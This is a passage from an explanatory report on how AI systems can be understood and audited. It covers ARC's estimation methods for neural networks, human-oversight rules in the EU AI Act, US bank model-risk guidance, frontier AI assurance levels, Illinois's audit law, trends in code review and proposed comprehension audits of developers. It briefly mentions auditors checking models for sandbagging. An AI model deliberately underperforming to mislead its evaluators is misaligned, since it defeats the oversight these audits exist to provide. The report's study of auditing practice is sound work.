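Estimating this average to within about 1% by testing would take around 21,000 random inputs. In a whole network, the algorithm also has to track how the neurons' values vary together. Doing this exactly would soon become unmanageable, so the algorithm keeps only a limited set of statistics called cumulants, the simplest of which are the mean and the variance.

This method beats random testing on wide networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports using it to estimate small probabilities and to train a network against the estimates. The proof in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* covers only the average over random weights as the network's width grows without limit, so it does not guarantee a good estimate for any particular network.

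The Alignment Research Center has also found methods that compete with random testing on several problems outside neural networks, described in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. One of these problems is estimating how many ways there are to satisfy a random logical formula. Exact counting is #P-complete, but good estimates for typical cases can be possible even where exact answers in the worst case are out of reach.

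A method can beat random testing on squared error without detecting rare failures. Suppose a network fails once in a million inputs. An estimate from 1,000 random tests has an average squared error of about 10⁻⁶ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁹. Guessing that the network never fails gives a squared error of (10⁻⁶)² = 10⁻¹², which is 1,000 times smaller. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point about a lock that opens on only one combination. An auditor needs to know whether the failure rate is zero or one in a million, and an estimate can have a small squared error without distinguishing the two.

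Trained networks are the larger obstacle. In its post on random networks, ARC calls handling trained ones "clearly essential" for practical use, but the 432-parameter network in its AlgZoo collection is still unsolved. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, some estimate from the weights will always do at least as well as random testing with the same amount of computation. This rests on the idea that when a network does something very unlikely for random weights, there must be a structural reason. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a type of random network for studying a formal version of that idea. If the idea is false, some networks could behave dangerously for no reason that any explanation or estimate could use.

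The plan also depends on a mathematical definition of catastrophe and a realistic description of the inputs the system will receive, and ARC has spent little time on either. For an outside auditor, watching training may be the hardest condition to meet. The ARC researcher thinks it is necessary because the structure of a finished network may be too well hidden for anyone to extract. The auditor would therefore have to rely on the builder's records of training or run her own software from the start.

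## What do audits and rules ask of reviewers today?

Auditors already have to judge AI systems without the guarantees that ARC is looking for. Laws, supervisory guidance and voluntary standards set out what auditors and other reviewers should do. Several of these texts call for someone to understand a system, but they differ on who that is and what that person must understand.

### The person who watches the system

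Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the version proposed in 2021, which *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes, overseers had to be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of such a system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, reads "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Lawmakers dropped "fully", the word closest to Ingalls's "entirely". Even the stricter version was about what a system can and cannot do, which a person may know without knowing how the system works.

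The people who oversee the system while it is in use need this understanding, and they must receive the system in a form that makes it possible. They must also be able to notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, avoid trusting it too readily, overrule it and stop the system. A nurse who oversees the hospital's pneumonia ratings might meet these requirements without seeing the tree if she knows that the ratings are unreliable for patients with asthma and has the authority to ignore them.

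Article 14 mentions interpretability only where it says that overseers should interpret the output taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". This seems to tie the requirement to whatever tools exist, good or bad.

An auditor who checks compliance with Article 14 has to decide how much understanding is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the need for clear standards for effective oversight, and Bodkin and colleagues also find that the required extent of understanding is poorly specified. One practical test would be to show the nurse a mix of sound and faulty ratings and count how many faulty ones she overrules. That would be better than asking her to explain the model, since people in the apartment experiments corrected a model's mistake less when they could see its weights.

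For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 100. But they are checking a single output, such as whether two photographs show the same man, and neither has to understand the network that matched them.

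### What bank supervisors expect

In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* for the models that banks use to approve loans, value investments and measure risk. It called for documentation detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", as well as its limitations and main assumptions.

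This is closer to the one-person standard than Article 14, because an outsider should be able to learn how the model works. It also resembles Parnas's rule that reviewers should have a design document to compare with the product. But "parties" can mean a team, and the guidance let banks give control of model risk to individuals, committees or both.

A bank could meet this requirement for an additive credit model by printing the model's curves and explaining where the data came from. For a neural network, the bank could document the layout, the data and the training. A newcomer who read all this would understand how the bank built the network, but not how the network produces a decision.

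The guidance centers on "effective challenge", in which objective, informed people look for a model's limitations and get the bank to act on them. These reviewers need technical competence, enough influence to bring about changes, and incentives to be critical, which are stronger when they work separately from the developers. The developers may explain the model to them but must not be their only source of information. The same concern for independence gives an auditor a reason to want to understand a component by herself.

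Reviewers then validate the model by examining its design and the evidence for it, monitoring it in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. At the hospital, examining the design could have exposed the asthma rule before anyone used it, whereas comparing outputs with outcomes might have exposed it only after patients had died.

The guidance also allowed for models that a bank cannot inspect. If a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank relies more on changing the inputs slightly to see how the output responds, and on comparing the model with others. If the bank hires outside reviewers, someone inside the bank must be able to understand and evaluate their results. Understanding those results may be far easier than understanding the model.

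In April 2026, the supervisors replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, now by "objective experts", but its passage on documentation no longer mentions people unfamiliar with the model. It also says that evaluating theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. A bank can therefore use interpretability as one of several kinds of evidence.

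The revised guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to decide for themselves how to control them. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a handwritten three-question tree would probably fall outside it. It does cover credit-scoring models, which are often learned components that one person can read.

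### Auditing a whole company

Some outside evaluators have written their own standards for the most capable models. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a voluntary checklist that evaluators can use to show they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it sets conditions for access to the AI system, its data and its documentation, but does not require access to the code, the development process or the developers. An evaluator could therefore satisfy the checklist without asking a developer to explain a decision.

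*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. Each level gives auditors more access and more reason for confidence in their conclusions than the one below. The last column gives the paper's January 2026 forecasts, which for the higher levels depend on large investments.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Who audits | When feasible |
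|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs, including written reasoning and output probabilities | One organisation or a small team | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some access to internals | Accredited organisations, with specialists if needed | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full internals of all models | Several accredited auditors and many subcontractors | Possibly early 2027 |
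| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and checks on hardware | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level of practice at the time. At that level, an auditor can report that three weeks of testing found no sign of a dangerous ability without having looked inside the model. At AAL-2, auditors examine a model's internals for particular purposes, such as checking whether it is sandbagging. "Comprehensive interpretability research" appears only at AAL-3, and even there the possible sources of error include unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended.

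One obstacle is secrecy, because a company that lets outsiders examine its weights risks leaking them. By January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried technology that would protect both the company's model and the auditor's tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that traditional software audits assume the auditor can inspect the code, whereas the access an AI evaluator gets determines her whole method.

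Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. But Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company's commitment includes testing what its staff understand.

Brundage and colleagues think an audit requires more than understanding the model. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computers, its security and how it makes decisions, because risks arise from how these things interact. They call it an "abstraction error" to judge one part in isolation and treat the result as a judgement on the whole. A reviewer would make this error by judging the hospital's tree without asking how doctors would use it.

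An audit this wide needs experts in several fields, because no one person is likely to have all the skills. Secrecy can divide the work further. Brundage and colleagues mention arrangements in which different auditors assess different parts of a company's operations, or in which only some members of a team may see certain information. These arrangements protect the company, but they also bring back the risk that everyone misses a fault between two parts. At AAL-2, one organisation acts as lead auditor, coordinating the work and taking responsibility for the result even if nobody in it has seen everything.

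Reviewers also have little time, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If a reviewer spent 75 working days tracing a single 200-token answer, the company might have replaced the model before she finished.

Audits are estimated, with great uncertainty, to cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels.

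### Annual audits in Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. The law made Illinois the third US state to regulate the safety of large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an auditor if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For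 a company just above the revenue threshold, these maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue.

The auditor judges whether the developer complies with the law. According to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, large developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, which covers subjects such as cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. An auditor could check when staff ran the tests, whether the tests were sound, and whether the results reached the people who approved the release. She would need to understand the tests, but not how the model writes an attack. If the developer had also promised to examine the model's internals, she would need to judge that work too.

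### Are people still reading the code?

Even taking the Illinois law into account, Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for auditing frontier AI that allows development to continue only with proof that the responsible people understand what they are building. They fear this understanding is declining. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and a person can approve code without understanding it.

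The companies' own code is secret, so the researchers studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from late 2025 to mid-2026. By the end, at least 17% of submitted changes showed traces of AI use, and the amount of code from regular contributors had risen by a median of 183%.

The share of changes that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% when no AI use was detected. It was typically about eight percentage points lower when AI use was detected, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024. That share later fell below 30%, or to about 40% counting only collections that were active throughout.

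Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026, they were at 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detected AI use and 46% for other changes.

Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. However, the reviewers may be doing as much work as before and spreading it over more code. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and gets 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments is

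2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

times what it was. This is only a rough calculation, because it combines a median for contributors with an average for all changes. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, and companies may review their private code differently. But if reviewers really are spreading the same effort over nearly three times as much code, they have less time to understand each line.

In a related proposal, Lin and others (2026) argue that oversight becomes empty when human understanding falls below a minimum level, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. As Bodkin and colleagues describe the proposal, institutions would regularly test what people understand without AI assistance and take corrective action if the results were too low. Lin and others do not specify how to run such tests at an AI company, or which work would have to stop after a failure.

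### An oral examination for developers

Bodkin and colleagues try to fill this gap with "comprehension audits", in which independent experts question the developers about their work, much as examiners question a student about a thesis.

The auditors spend time inside the company learning its systems and following its research. They then choose a "contribution", a meaningful piece of work such as a finished experiment, a new training dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. Hundreds of AI agents may have worked on it, but the people who directed the work and accepted the results are responsible for all of it.

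Auditors can choose a contribution because it is important or new, or because the records suggest that nobody looked closely at what the AI produced. They should also choose some at random. If a share p of all contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 17 audits, the chance is 99% if p = 25% but only 58% if p = 5%. At p = 5%, the auditors would need 90 audits to reach 99%.

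The developers learn about the audit only after the auditors have prepared and shortly before the meeting, so they have little time to cram. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. The developers explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what they found. They may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what the developers understood when they approved it.

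Auditors need to ask follow-up questions. In a fictional example from Bodkin and colleagues, a team describes the overall design well enough to pass, and the auditors discover its lack of understanding only when they ask for more detail.

Developers need a deep understanding of the design, the behaviour of the software they built and the process they followed, but only familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of the results. They need to know no more about a model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour than is usual in the industry.

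The auditors then give one of three grades. A pass means the developers understood every aspect well enough, perhaps with minor gaps. A conditional pass sets a deadline for fixing a less critical weakness, such as one caused by a colleague leaving. A single critical gap is enough for a failure.

After a failure, the developers must stop work on the contribution, and the company must pause all releases that depend on it, including internal ones. These restrictions last until the auditors confirm that the developers have corrected the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The company can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individual developers should face no punishment, because fear would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

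A team can pass without doing good work. In a second fictional example, a team takes a shortcut to meet a deadline and passes because it understands exactly what it has put off. Bodkin and colleagues address errors of scientific judgement through recommendations and do not count them as failures of comprehension.

Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading AI company. The researchers propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, done by two auditors working full-time for about three months. They estimate that the pilot would take the auditors about 1,000 hours, or 45 per audit, and the company's staff about 150 hours. The auditors would grade separately at first, and the researchers want them to agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps, it would be hard to know whether the developers understood their work well or the questions were too easy.

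### Why the examination stops short of one person and the model

Bodkin and colleagues considered requiring that one named individual be able to answer for all aspects of a contribution, but rejected this as unreasonable because AI research is collaborative. Their rule requires that someone understand each important aspect, but allows this to be a different person for each one. This is weaker than the one-person standard, which requires a single person to understand them all.

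The difference can be large. Suppose a team has four members and the auditors ask about five subjects. Each member has a 60% chance of understanding any given subject, independently of the others. The chance that every subject has at least one person who understands it is

(1 − 0.4⁴)⁵ ≈ 88%.

The chance that at least one member understands all five is

1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)⁴ ≈ 28%.

Most teams of this kind would meet the collective rule but fail the one-person standard. The collective rule is therefore much easier for companies to meet, but it protects less against faults that lie between two people's areas. The auditors can partly make up for this because their design questions cover how the components work together, so someone has to understand the connections.

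The auditors come closer to the one-person standard because they have to conduct the meeting and justify their grades from their own understanding, though they may use AI to prepare. But they need to understand only one contribution at a time, and more than one auditor can take part.

The exemption for model internals matters more for learned components. Suppose a team adds medical texts to a model's training data, and the model then becomes more willing to recommend drugs. The developers must be able to say where the texts came from, how they changed the training, which tests they ran and what surprised them. They don't have to say which features or circuits changed, so they could pass while knowing very little about what the model had learned.

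This exemption is hard to avoid, since a company would fail almost every audit if its staff had to explain the root causes of a large model's behaviour. But its scope depends on what people in the industry generally understand. If interpretability methods improved and developers commonly used them, auditors could expect better answers about how models work internally without any change to the rule.

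Some other fields do examine individuals. Bodkin and colleagues mention licensing for nuclear reactor operators and certification for pilots. They point out that regimes such as nuclear licensing test knowledge of engineered systems whose theoretical principles are well understood. An examiner can ask a reactor operator what will happen if a cooling pump stops, then use physics and the plant's design to mark the answer.

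She would have no such answer to most questions about a language model's internals. The exceptions are questions about the few mechanisms that researchers have explained and tested. For example, she could ask a developer to explain the bracket-counting mistake in Gao's sparse model, and to predict what the model will do with a new list before she runs it.
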